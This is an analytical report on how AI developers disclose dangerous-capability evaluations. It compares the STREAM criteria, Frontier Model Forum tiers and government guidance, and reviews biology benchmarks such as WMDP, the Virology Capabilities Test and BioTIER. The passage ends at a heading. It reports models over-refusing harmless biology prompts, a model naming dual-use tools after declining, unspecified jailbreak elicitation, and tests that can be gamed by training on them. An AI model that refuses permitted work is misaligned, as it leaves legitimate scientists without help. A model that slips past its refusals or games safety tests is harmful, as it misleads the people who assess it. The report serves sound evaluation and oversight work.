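Astra was unreleased when OpenAI first warned about it, so the warning did not point attackers to a model they could simply sign up to use. A model that anyone can download is a harder case because its developer cannot recall the copies.

The Forum's advice on such models is inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, in its entry on models tested, since outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. But it tells developers, in its discussion of results-dependent information, not to publish which model they tested if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A publicly available model with such a weakness falls under both rules. The Forum suggests sharing details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set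 period such as 12 months, but copies that people have already downloaded may never be fixed.

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are less hazardous in that case, because the test found nothing to exploit, and outsiders need them to check the claim. This claim also most needs checking, because companies have a financial reason to conclude that their models have not crossed a threshold. If a model has crossed the threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

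Publishing less after worrying results can reveal those results. Suppose Larkfield tests a model on five skills and publishes every score except those that seem dangerous to reveal. A reader who sees four low scores and a blank will guess that the model did well on the fifth skill. Larkfield could avoid this by deciding before the test which scores it will publish, whatever the results.

### What STREAM requires

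STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks but only partly fits human-volunteer trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous answers. The Forum's tiers apply to all three.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What danger the test concerns and what its scores would mean |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, of what kind, and who or what marked the answers |
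| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model testers used, with which safeguards, and how they brought out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts, or some other point of comparison, did |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed |

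At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test. A test marked by people is exempt from the three criteria on automatic marking, and a test with a human baseline is exempt from the two criteria for tests without one.

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For the number of questions, for example, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If testers used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how they chose the questions. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum and nothing otherwise. By STREAM's strict standard, a report that does not fully satisfy every applicable criterion lacks the information needed for independent scrutiny.

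The information has to be in the model report itself. If a company uses a published benchmark and omits the human scores, it gets no credit for them, even if they appear in the original paper. This strictness is reasonable because few readers will look up a dozen papers to interpret one report.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a high score does not mean that the model is safe. A company could get full marks for describing a bad test, but readers of the report could then see that the test was bad.

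### Threat model, score ranges and an example question

The three criteria on threat relevance connect a test to the danger that a threshold describes.

A report must state the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI abilities that would matter. For full credit, it must also justify the test as a measure of those abilities and mention any major limitations. In STREAM's invented sample text, the actors are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. Specialised laboratory techniques would be a major barrier for many such groups, so the fictional developer tests whether the model can solve problems in laboratory work as well as someone with a PhD. Readers could object that $15,000 is too low, or that laboratory skill is not the main obstacle. An attacker would learn that some laboratory techniques are difficult, but not which ones.

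A report must also explain how much a score can prove. In STREAM's sample, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60% and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and further tests are needed.

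The two results differ in strength because the test is easy. Suppose that 95% of models with the dangerous skill would pass it, that half of the models without the skill would pass too, and that before the test there is a 50% chance that the model has the skill. If the model fails, the chance falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

If it passes, the chance rises only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

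Passing a very hard test would be strong evidence that a model has the capability, but failing it would be only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A reader who knows the score but not the test's difficulty can't tell how strong the evidence is.

For full credit, the developer must state whether it set these ranges before or after running the test. In the sample, the developer registered them in advance with an outside party. Score ranges are among the safest things to publish, since they describe what the developer will conclude rather than how to do anything.

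Finally, STREAM requires a report to include an example question and answer, but allows major redactions as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Its own example, a question about altering a pathogen, hides the pathogen, the trait, the genes and almost all of the answer. A biologist could still tell from the remaining text whether the test was demanding. The text shows that the model had to plan a long piece of work rather than recall a fact, that a good answer runs to about a thousand words, and that the question is close to average difficulty for the test.

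Developers still have to check what readers can infer from the visible words. The sample gives the number of steps in the hidden procedure, which is harmless when the procedure is fictional but might help someone identify a real one.

### Attestation in place of detail

If a developer can't safely publish something that STREAM requires, it can use an attestation instead. The developer must confirm in its report that it gave the specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. STREAM suggests attestations for details of how testers got around a model's safeguards and for sensitive elicitation methods. It also accepts them elsewhere if the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

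How much an attestation is worth depends on what the reviewer did. Suppose Larkfield keeps its elicitation methods secret and asks a government institute to attest to them. The institute might state that:

- it received a description of the methods;
- it read the description and found that Larkfield had used every technique the institute would have tried; or
- it tested the model for two weeks with its own techniques and could not get a higher score.

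STREAM requires an attestation to be relevant to the withheld information, and all three statements arguably are. But receiving a document is no evidence that its contents are sound. A useful attestation would say what the reviewer saw, which question it answered and how long it had. It would also say who paid for the work and whether Larkfield refused any requests or could edit the statement.

Some accountability checks suit attestation better than others. A reviewer can confirm that a model stayed below a hidden pass mark, or that secret questions measure the right skill. To confirm that nobody moved the pass mark, the reviewer must also have seen the earlier version, and to compare developers, the reviewer needs to see material from several of them. Attestation is least useful for contesting the level of a threshold. Whether a threshold should be set at a thousand deaths depends partly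 on how much risk people are willing to accept, which a reviewer's technical knowledge can't settle.

### Where the two standards conflict

The Frontier Model Forum would already show sensitive details to much the same people who would serve as reviewers under STREAM, but it does not ask them to tell the public what they concluded. Asking them to do so would resolve much, but not all, of the conflict between the two standards.

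The Forum restricts full threat models because wide disclosure could spread hazardous information, while under STREAM, developers should publish enough of the threat model for readers to see whether the test is relevant and what it misses. A developer can satisfy both by publishing the type of actor, the general route and the abilities of concern. Bottlenecks are harder to handle, because STREAM's reporting template suggests that developers justify their interest in an ability by, for example, relating it to current bottlenecks. If Larkfield did this precisely for each of several tests, it could end up publishing the three steps that defeat most amateurs. It would do better to publish only the kind of difficulty and let a reviewer check the tests against the list of steps.

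The Forum supports publishing the full methods of public benchmarks, but wants in-depth methods for other tests to stay within trusted networks because they may involve hazardous datasets or proprietary material. STREAM recommends reporting the same details whether or not the benchmark is public, because small choices can change a score. Most of these details are harmless. In one sample, three people mark the answers to each question without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Their marks differ on 23% of the questions, and after discussion they exclude 7% of the responses. Readers can use these figures to judge how reliable the marking was, and the figures are of no use to an attacker. The Forum also wants the method of analysis to be public in enough detail for critical assessment, so its argument for secrecy applies only to the parts of a method with dangerous content.

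The Forum fears that details of elicitation, meaning how testers enhanced a model, could draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse the model. It acknowledges in a footnote that many experts favour publishing these details, but it did not find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. STREAM calls for a detailed account of elicitation, including prompt design, any data used for further training and the limits on computing time.

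The reason is that a low score can mean either a weak model or a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. STREAM includes a table of invented results in which a model averages 47.3% with standard methods, 52.6% with added supporting software, and 63.7% when testers also give it more resources and use the best of five attempts. A developer that treated any score below 60% as ruling out a dangerous skill would have ruled it out under the first two conditions but not the third.

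The Forum has a better case for withholding elicitation techniques than for withholding methods such as marking schemes, which help people assess a model rather than get more out of it. Readers can still learn a good deal about the elicitation effort without learning the techniques. In another sample, STREAM's fictional developer reports using 47 jailbreak techniques, along with other methods, without describing any of them. It adds that its team spent six weeks and 240 working hours developing them. The Forum, too, would allow developers to publish the hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. Hours are an imperfect guide to the quality of the work, because a skilled team may achieve more in a day than an unskilled one does in a month. A reviewer should therefore examine the techniques and attest to their quality.

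The Forum would publish the general level of risk and share detailed interpretation only with trusted networks. Under STREAM, developers would explain which tests mattered most, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how much time the safety team had to consider the results and whether there were notable disagreements. In STREAM's example, three of eight team members dissent. This information is more likely to embarrass a company than to help an attacker, so it should be public. Developers would also forecast when a model might reach the next threshold. An attacker could use the forecast to decide when to try again, but governments and other defenders need the warning more.

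### How three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to report without it.

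For most tests, two analysts independently judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one did so at first for Gemini. All three authors then discussed the judgements, voting in the few cases where they couldn't agree, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might apply it differently.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one report fully satisfied the criterion. No report met the minimum for the other seven. The count of 16 combines the best practices of all three companies. For its own best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Each company could have improved its report by copying the others. For the same virology test, for example, Google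 DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven unmet criteria. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

One of Anthropic's tests was especially hard to interpret without example questions. It consisted of 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether they called for recalling facts, planning or giving detailed technical answers. The companies may have left out questions for fear of helping attackers or leaking test material, but a company can redact a question, and publishing one leaks much less than publishing them all. OpenAI had printed redacted examples in a 2024 study. In March 2025, before any of the three reports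 came out, the Frontier Model Forum had also recommended including one example question. All three companies belong to the Forum, but they did not follow this recommendation, even though it came from the more cautious of the two standards.

Security is an even weaker explanation for not stating what would have changed the conclusion, because a company can do so without describing any test content. In STREAM's sample, the developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as scoring above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks or improving novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how the results would combine. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. They suggest publishing a non-binding,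 indicative set of results in advance, which the company could revise as it learned more.

### How harmless omissions can mislead

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify all the correct answers to each question. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%, so o3 got about a quarter more questions right.

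Lucky guesses are much less likely in the harder format. If a question has five options and one correct answer, a random guess succeeds one time in five. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers. Reed and colleagues also suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, near 59%. Scores can level off well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

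OpenAI did not hide the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But the report did not warn that the easier format might conceal progress. OpenAI had clearly explained a similar choice for another test, which it changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A short explanation for the virology test could have stopped readers from concluding that a dangerous skill had levelled off.

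Google DeepMind's report could mislead in a similar way. It showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but it did not compare the model with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did. The comparison with experts gives a very different impression of how close the model is to a threshold than the comparison with earlier models.

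These omissions had no security benefit, because the expert scores were already public and a note about answer formats would not help anyone build a weapon. Reviewers who look only for dangerous content in a draft report will not notice such gaps, so someone also needs to check whether the facts that remain give a fair picture.

Reed and colleagues recommended more comparisons of this kind, because theirs covered only a few months of releases and reporting seemed to be getting more detailed. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared disclosures by eight developers, including reports on newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic listed many biological tests and detailed their methods. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but disclosed no methods, and the entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba mention no such tests.

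However, the Institute recorded which kinds of information were present rather than grading them against STREAM. Its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists human and expert baselines, which Reed and colleagues found missing from the benchmark results. A report can therefore get credit for covering a topic without meeting specific criteria for it. *Evaluation Cards* is meant to monitor public reporting continuously and on a large scale, but it describes itself as permissive rather than as a prescriptive checklist. Neither project shows whether companies have since met the seven criteria that all three reports missed.

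### Guidance from governments

The US standards agency, NIST, also released draft guidance on evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices are voluntary and cover only benchmarks that run automatically. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures an ability directly or through a proxy, to report uncertainty and to avoid claiming more than the results support. The draft also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.

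In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft. The network began in 2024 as a group of government AI safety institutes, and its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and, if they refine their prompts or scoring as they go, to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would help a reviewer attest that testers had made a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities.

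The document leaves out red-teaming, trials with human volunteers and the interpretation of results, all of which can matter when a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of the difficulties of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

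In a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to publish at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It asks them to withhold datasets with safety-critical information, insights from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and questions that might end up in training data. The post distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do.

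The two differ in how they handle uncertain risks. The Forum wants high confidence that something is safe before it circulates more widely, while ISED makes transparency the default and asks evaluators to think carefully about what to withhold. A marking scheme that a developer has never checked for hazards would therefore stay private under the Forum's rule but be published under ISED's. ISED has the better default for marking schemes, sample sizes and margins of error, because publishing them carries minimal risk and omitting them can mislead readers. The Forum's caution makes more sense for methods of defeating a model's safeguards, and ISED would also exclude from public reports any detail that could help attackers.

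Readers can learn a lot from a margin of error, and publishing one is harmless. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so another model that scored 87 might be no better. If Larkfield had set its threshold at 85% on such a test, it could not confidently claim that the first model was below the threshold.

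When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, ISED recommends explaining how evaluators created and checked it, describing its contents in general terms, and possibly providing synthetic examples. Larkfield could write a question with the same structure and difficulty as its real ones but about a harmless subject. This avoids the risk that readers will fill in the gaps in a redacted question, but readers would have to trust that the invented question resembles the real ones. A reviewer could attest to this.

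ISED also points evaluators to a reporting template from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that wrote the AI 800-2 draft. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that NIST has also drafted templates for describing datasets and models, with comments open until 16 September 2026. Templates make reports easier to compare, but ISED warns that rigid ones can encourage gaming. A company could fill in every box with sentences too vague to be wrong. STREAM's questions are narrow to help prevent this. For example, companies are asked to report what expertise the question writers had and whether anyone independent checked the answers, rather than how they developed the test.

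## Test questions: what has been released, redacted or kept private

Developers withhold task specifics, such as questions and answers, more often than any other element. The risk of misuse and the need to keep tests reliable can both justify this. Still, four groups of biological tests differ widely in how much of this material their developers released.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published thousands of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built its Virology Capabilities Test, but the questions are private. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones. For its *Code World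 Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta evaluated a downloadable coding model with public and private tests, and developed two of the private ones itself.

| Test | Who decided what to release | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The test's makers, with outside experts and lawyers | 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 122 biology questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | How experts wrote and checked the questions, general topics, human and model scores | The set of 322 questions |
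| BioTIER | SecureBio | List of topics, number of prompts on each, nine prompts, model scores | The other 533 prompts and a held-out set |
| Meta's two proxy tests | Meta, which built them with outside experts | How experts wrote the questions, number of questions, model scores | The questions and the organisms they concern |

### Public questions close to the hazard

When Li and colleagues began, companies' tests for dangerous knowledge were mostly private, so other researchers could not repeat them or use them to make models safer. To publish a test without publishing the dangerous knowledge, they wrote questions about its precursors (things a person would learn on the way to it), neighbours (less sensitive facts on the same subject) and components (single parts of a larger whole). They expected a model that knew these things to know the more dangerous material too.

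At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team also asked experts to flag sensitive questions and removed every question that anyone flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Lawyers then helped check the whole set against US export controls. The team left out some areas of biology altogether because even naming them in a public test seemed unwise.

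This screening held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. Two open models scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the public biology questions and about the same on the private ones. The researchers then applied a training method meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Scores on the public questions fell to 29.3% and 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and those on the private questions fell by a similar amount.

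Other developers could copy this approach by publishing a proxy, keeping a more sensitive set private, and reporting how closely the two sets of scores agree. However, the check involved only two models, and the same team produced both sets in the same format. Outsiders can repeat the public half of the comparison but have to trust the team about the private half. The test also measures knowledge rather than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues consider a low score good evidence that a model can't help much with a weapon, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it can.

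WMDP's questions have also become too easy for the test to distinguish well between models. The four open models in Meta's report scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions, but between 24% and 41% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. Meta used 1,273 biology questions, whereas Li and colleagues count 1,520, so anyone reporting a WMDP score should specify which version they used.

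### Answers that are not on the web

For the Virology Capabilities Test, 68 experts submitted more than 500 troubleshooting questions, many with images, based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

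SecureBio points out that researchers use all the remaining techniques every day for beneficial work. There is still a case for keeping the answers private, because the questions test knowledge that people cannot easily find online, and publishing the answers would give everyone advice that researchers usually get from experienced colleagues. The argument that the information is already public is therefore much weaker for this test than for WMDP, which includes some topics partly because unskilled people could easily read about them online.

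Outsiders can still learn a lot from the scores. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio reported that it outperformed every expert who took the test.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the answer key is right. The experts' low average could mean that the questions are difficult or that some are ambiguous. SecureBio takes it as a sign that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus. It also noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and a virologist would need to see those questions to decide which answers were right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that example questions are usually available for analysis, but a few examples cannot show how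 many of the other answers are wrong.

Meta sorts its biological tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of dual-use skills (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), and private high-risk tests. It puts the Virology Capabilities Test in the dual-use group. The high-risk group covers work with harmful organisms or toxins, or with deliberately chosen substitutes. For one of its own tests, Meta had specialists choose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and write 60 laboratory procedures for them. The test has 400 questions based on these procedures. Meta published these numbers but did not name the organisms, since naming them might help readers work out which dangerous organisms they represent.

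This is much more than Meta disclosed about its biological testing of Llama 4, and it lets readers check the private results indirectly. Meta's new model scored lowest of the four open models on all five private biology tests and on the public WMDP biology questions. Anyone can download the four models and repeat the public test. Getting the same ranking would give them some reason to believe the private results, although a model could still have an unusual strength that only the private tests detect.

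Meta gives human scores for the three private tests that SecureBio made, but not for its own two. On the laboratory procedures test, the new model scored 43.6% and the other three scored between 46% and 51%, but readers can't tell whether an expert would score 30% or 90%. Meta bases its conclusion that releasing the model would add little risk mainly on the comparison with other open models. Publishing an expert score would help readers judge how dangerous all four models are without revealing any questions.

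### How BioTIER separates dangerous biology from the rest

BioTIER tests which prompts a model will answer rather than its knowledge. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues sorted the prompts by potential harm, ease of misuse and scientific necessity.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get answers |
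|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | Nobody, except vetted people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods that people could misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Everyone |

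The Catastrophe Avoidance set makes up nearly half of the test, but Marshall and colleagues believe this kind of knowledge is a tiny fraction of biology. They recommend that developers also remove it from training data.

Prompts on the same subject can belong to either set. Asking why governments regulate dangerous pathogens is harmless, but asking for detailed help in evading those rules is not. Marshall and colleagues devoted 10 of the 24 harmless topics to questions close to the line between the two sets, to mark its safe side. They also varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not succeed just by refusing any prompt containing an alarming word.

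The results show that models have trouble finding the line. Of the 52 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the prompts that it should have refused (96.4%), but it also answered the smallest share of the harmless ones (76.3%). It consistently refused 33 harmless prompts, 23 of which were among the 60 close to the line. Marshall and colleagues conclude that such models are too strict near the line rather than about biology in general. That is mostly right, but the model also consistently refused 10 of the other 84 harmless prompts (about 12%), including questions about protein engineering, which is enough to be a considerable nuisance to honest biologists.

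The experts' classifications are judgements too. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about where some prompts belong, and describe the boundary as a gradient. They also score only whether a model supplies the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer is correct or useful, so confident but wrong instructions get the same score as correct ones.

### Publishing a list of forbidden topics

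Marshall and colleagues write that they "release BioTIER", but most of the prompts are not public. The paper itself contains:

- all 53 topics, each with a brief description and the number of prompts;
- the regulated pathogens and toxins that the prompts mention, with the number of prompts about each;
- nine complete prompts, three from each set;
- the grading method and the models' scores.

The data are available on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes access for AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. Others have already used the test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new model scored 64.6% on the dangerous prompts, the second-highest score of 13 models.

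A list of forbidden topics can show attackers what experts fear most, and a shorter list reveals more. Suppose Larkfield publishes which steps of its invented 40-step process its model must not help with. If it lists only the three bottlenecks, it reveals all 13.3 bits of information needed to identify them. If it lists 20 steps that include the three, 1,140 of the 9,880 possible combinations remain, so it reveals only about 3.1 bits. But a model that refuses to discuss half of the process will turn away many honest users.

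BioTIER reduces this conflict by publishing broad topics and keeping the full set of precise prompts private. The public topics describe kinds of knowledge, such as ways of getting around biosecurity rules, and many prompts concern pathogens and toxins that governments already list publicly. The prompts come without answers, so publishing three dangerous ones does little harm. Publishing all 249 would be riskier, because a beginner could use them as a list of what to ask, and a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those prompts. However, because the full set is private, an outside biologist can object to a topic but can't argue that a particular prompt belongs in a different set.

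A topic can become more sensitive once it is paired with a test result. On one Catastrophe Avoidance topic, most of the 52 models answered every prompt, and even the most cautious models answered many. Marshall and colleagues reported this result but labelled the topic only "CA-1". Readers learn enough to hold developers to account for a serious gap in safeguards, without attackers learning where it is. Developers with access to the prompts can find and fix the gap.

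Companies can make such fixes quickly in models that run on their own servers. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on the dangerous prompts and hardly changed on the harmless ones. SecureBio could therefore name the topic once the main developers had closed the gap, though the gap would remain in models that people have already downloaded.

Marshall and colleagues named the models in their ranking, including one that refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts. This shows attackers which models are permissive, but it probably gives them little help, because anyone can find a permissive model by trying a few. The ranking also puts public pressure on developers whose models refuse very little. Stating which topics each model answers would save an attacker more work, and Marshall and colleagues avoided doing so.

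### Rules for withholding

SecureBio also uses BioTIER to decide what to leave out of its own reports. Under its principles for assessing models, it withholds information as hazardous if the information is in the BioTIER refusal set or if consultation with academics, civil society and governments supports withholding it. It also withholds protected intellectual property. AI developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but cannot use redactions to hide unfavourable findings.

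A written rule is better than deciding case by case, because readers can compare a redaction with the published list of topics. However, SecureBio wrote the prompts, classified them and applies the classification to its own reports. The outside consultation could be a useful check, but only if readers know when it took place. SecureBio could state for each redaction whether it relied on BioTIER, on consultation or on both. It could usually name the BioTIER set as well, but naming the topic might sometimes reveal a gap like CA-1.

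The principles also require SecureBio to say whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. A redaction is material if it hides something a competent reader would need in order to agree or disagree with the conclusion. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 contains a redaction that was not material. The model declined to recommend a protein-design tool for a dual-use purpose, but then named correct tools anyway. SecureBio quoted the answer but replaced the purpose and the tools with bracketed descriptions. Readers can still see that the refusal failed, and the missing details would not change that finding.

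If SecureBio had instead hidden how often this happened, readers could not have judged whether it was a rare slip or a serious weakness. A statement that the redaction is material would at least warn them not to rely on the conclusion as if they had seen all the evidence. SecureBio's own statement is less reassuring when the redacted information concerns the quality of its own test, because an attestation would need to come from someone else.

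### Keeping a test valid

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, and its effect depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to WMDP may cause a false alarm, while one that has learned to refuse the specific prompts in BioTIER will look safer than it is. Developers also have a commercial reason to want a good refusal score, so a leak of BioTIER would be more dangerous than a leak of a knowledge test. But a developer could make a knowledge test misleading too, by training a model to forget only what the test covers.

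SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests. These are distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. It forbids companies from training on the tests and does not give them the answers to the private tests it runs for them. It also withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.

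Suppose Larkfield has shared 200 questions with other companies and held back 50 of similar difficulty. A model scores 80% on the shared questions and 60% on the held-back ones. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone, and Larkfield should suspect a leak. With only 10 held-back questions, the margin would be about 31 points and the same gap would be weak evidence of a leak. The comparison also fails if the held-back questions are harder. WMDP's 122 private questions have this weakness because they were withheld for being sensitive rather than chosen at random.

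When a tester sends a held-out question to a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to record it, so the ban on training matters for these questions too. Meta protects some of its private hacking tests in another way. It wrote 12 templates and can generate many versions of each by changing the layout of the computer's memory. A model that has memorised one version still has to solve the next, although it may have learned the general approach.

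SecureBio also reports only summary scores, so that developers can't identify particular questions and train for them. Summary scores also hide some information from the public, since a rise from 50% to 60% could reflect a small improvement in every skill or a large one in the most worrying skill. Scores for a few broad groups of questions would reveal more without identifying any question, provided that each group was large and the scores did not expose a gap in safeguards. SecureBio partly makes up for the missing detail with a public dashboard of all its model scores, which covers more than three years and nine companies. Outsiders can use it to follow trends and compare developers without seeing the questions.

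### Biology, software and AI research

Nobody can take back a biological answer once people know it, and a vaccine or treatment may take years to develop. Public data poses a related problem. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers chose not to train their models on virology data, but others can train models on it later if it remains on the web. One researcher told Axios that legitimate scientists should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. The same approach suits hazardous test questions, which may never become safe to publish.

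Software tests can often become public sooner. Meta used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions. These tasks have artificial targets, so publishing them does not expose a real system. Testers can release tasks that involve real flaws once users have installed the fixes. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, August 2026) reports on an open letter that says AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. However, some systems never receive updates, and attackers may be able to reuse a technique after the original flaw is fixed.

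Publishing tests of a model's ability to do AI research carries less risk of direct harm. If Larkfield asks a model to train a small language model 20% faster, a reader who sees the task learns nothing about attacking anyone. Larkfield would keep the task secret mainly because later models might memorise the solution and rivals might copy its methods. Larkfield can publish the task after replacing it, but might withhold the best solutions, because a real advance in training could be commercially valuable and could also speed up less careful developers.

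Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and digital signatures, can be harder to fix than flaws in other software. Engineers can replace a weak algorithm, but they may have to change every system that uses it, and the new algorithm cannot protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already copied. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. It explained that neither attack affected any systems in use.

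The companies were more guarded on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The announcement warned defenders without giving attackers a method, but people without access to the findings cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

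For some attacks, a company could prove its claim without revealing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A company that wanted to keep such code secret could let an outsider choose the message and the public key, then return a forged signature. Attackers would still learn that a method exists. This kind of test also would not work for the AES result, a subtle improvement in speed that experts have to examine even with a computer-checked proof. For such findings, and for most hazardous biology, outsiders would need someone who has seen the work to vouch for it.

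## Human uplift trials published in 2026

A model that answers hard biology questions may still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Uplift trials measure what people achieve with a model, so they come closer than question sets to testing a threshold like Larkfield's. Researchers published detailed accounts of three such trials in 2026, although the Frontier Model Forum had advised against publishing the in-depth methods of uplift studies.

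### How a trial works

In a trial like Larkfield's, researchers recruit participants who resemble the threshold's actor class and randomly give some of them the model. The rest, the control group, have only ordinary tools. The assignment is random because participants who chose to use the model might also be keener or better with computers. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the same time limit. Graders mark the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from, and the researchers summarise the gap between the groups in one figure, the effect size.

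Careful researchers register their main measure and method of analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that best suits them.

### Differences, ratios and odds

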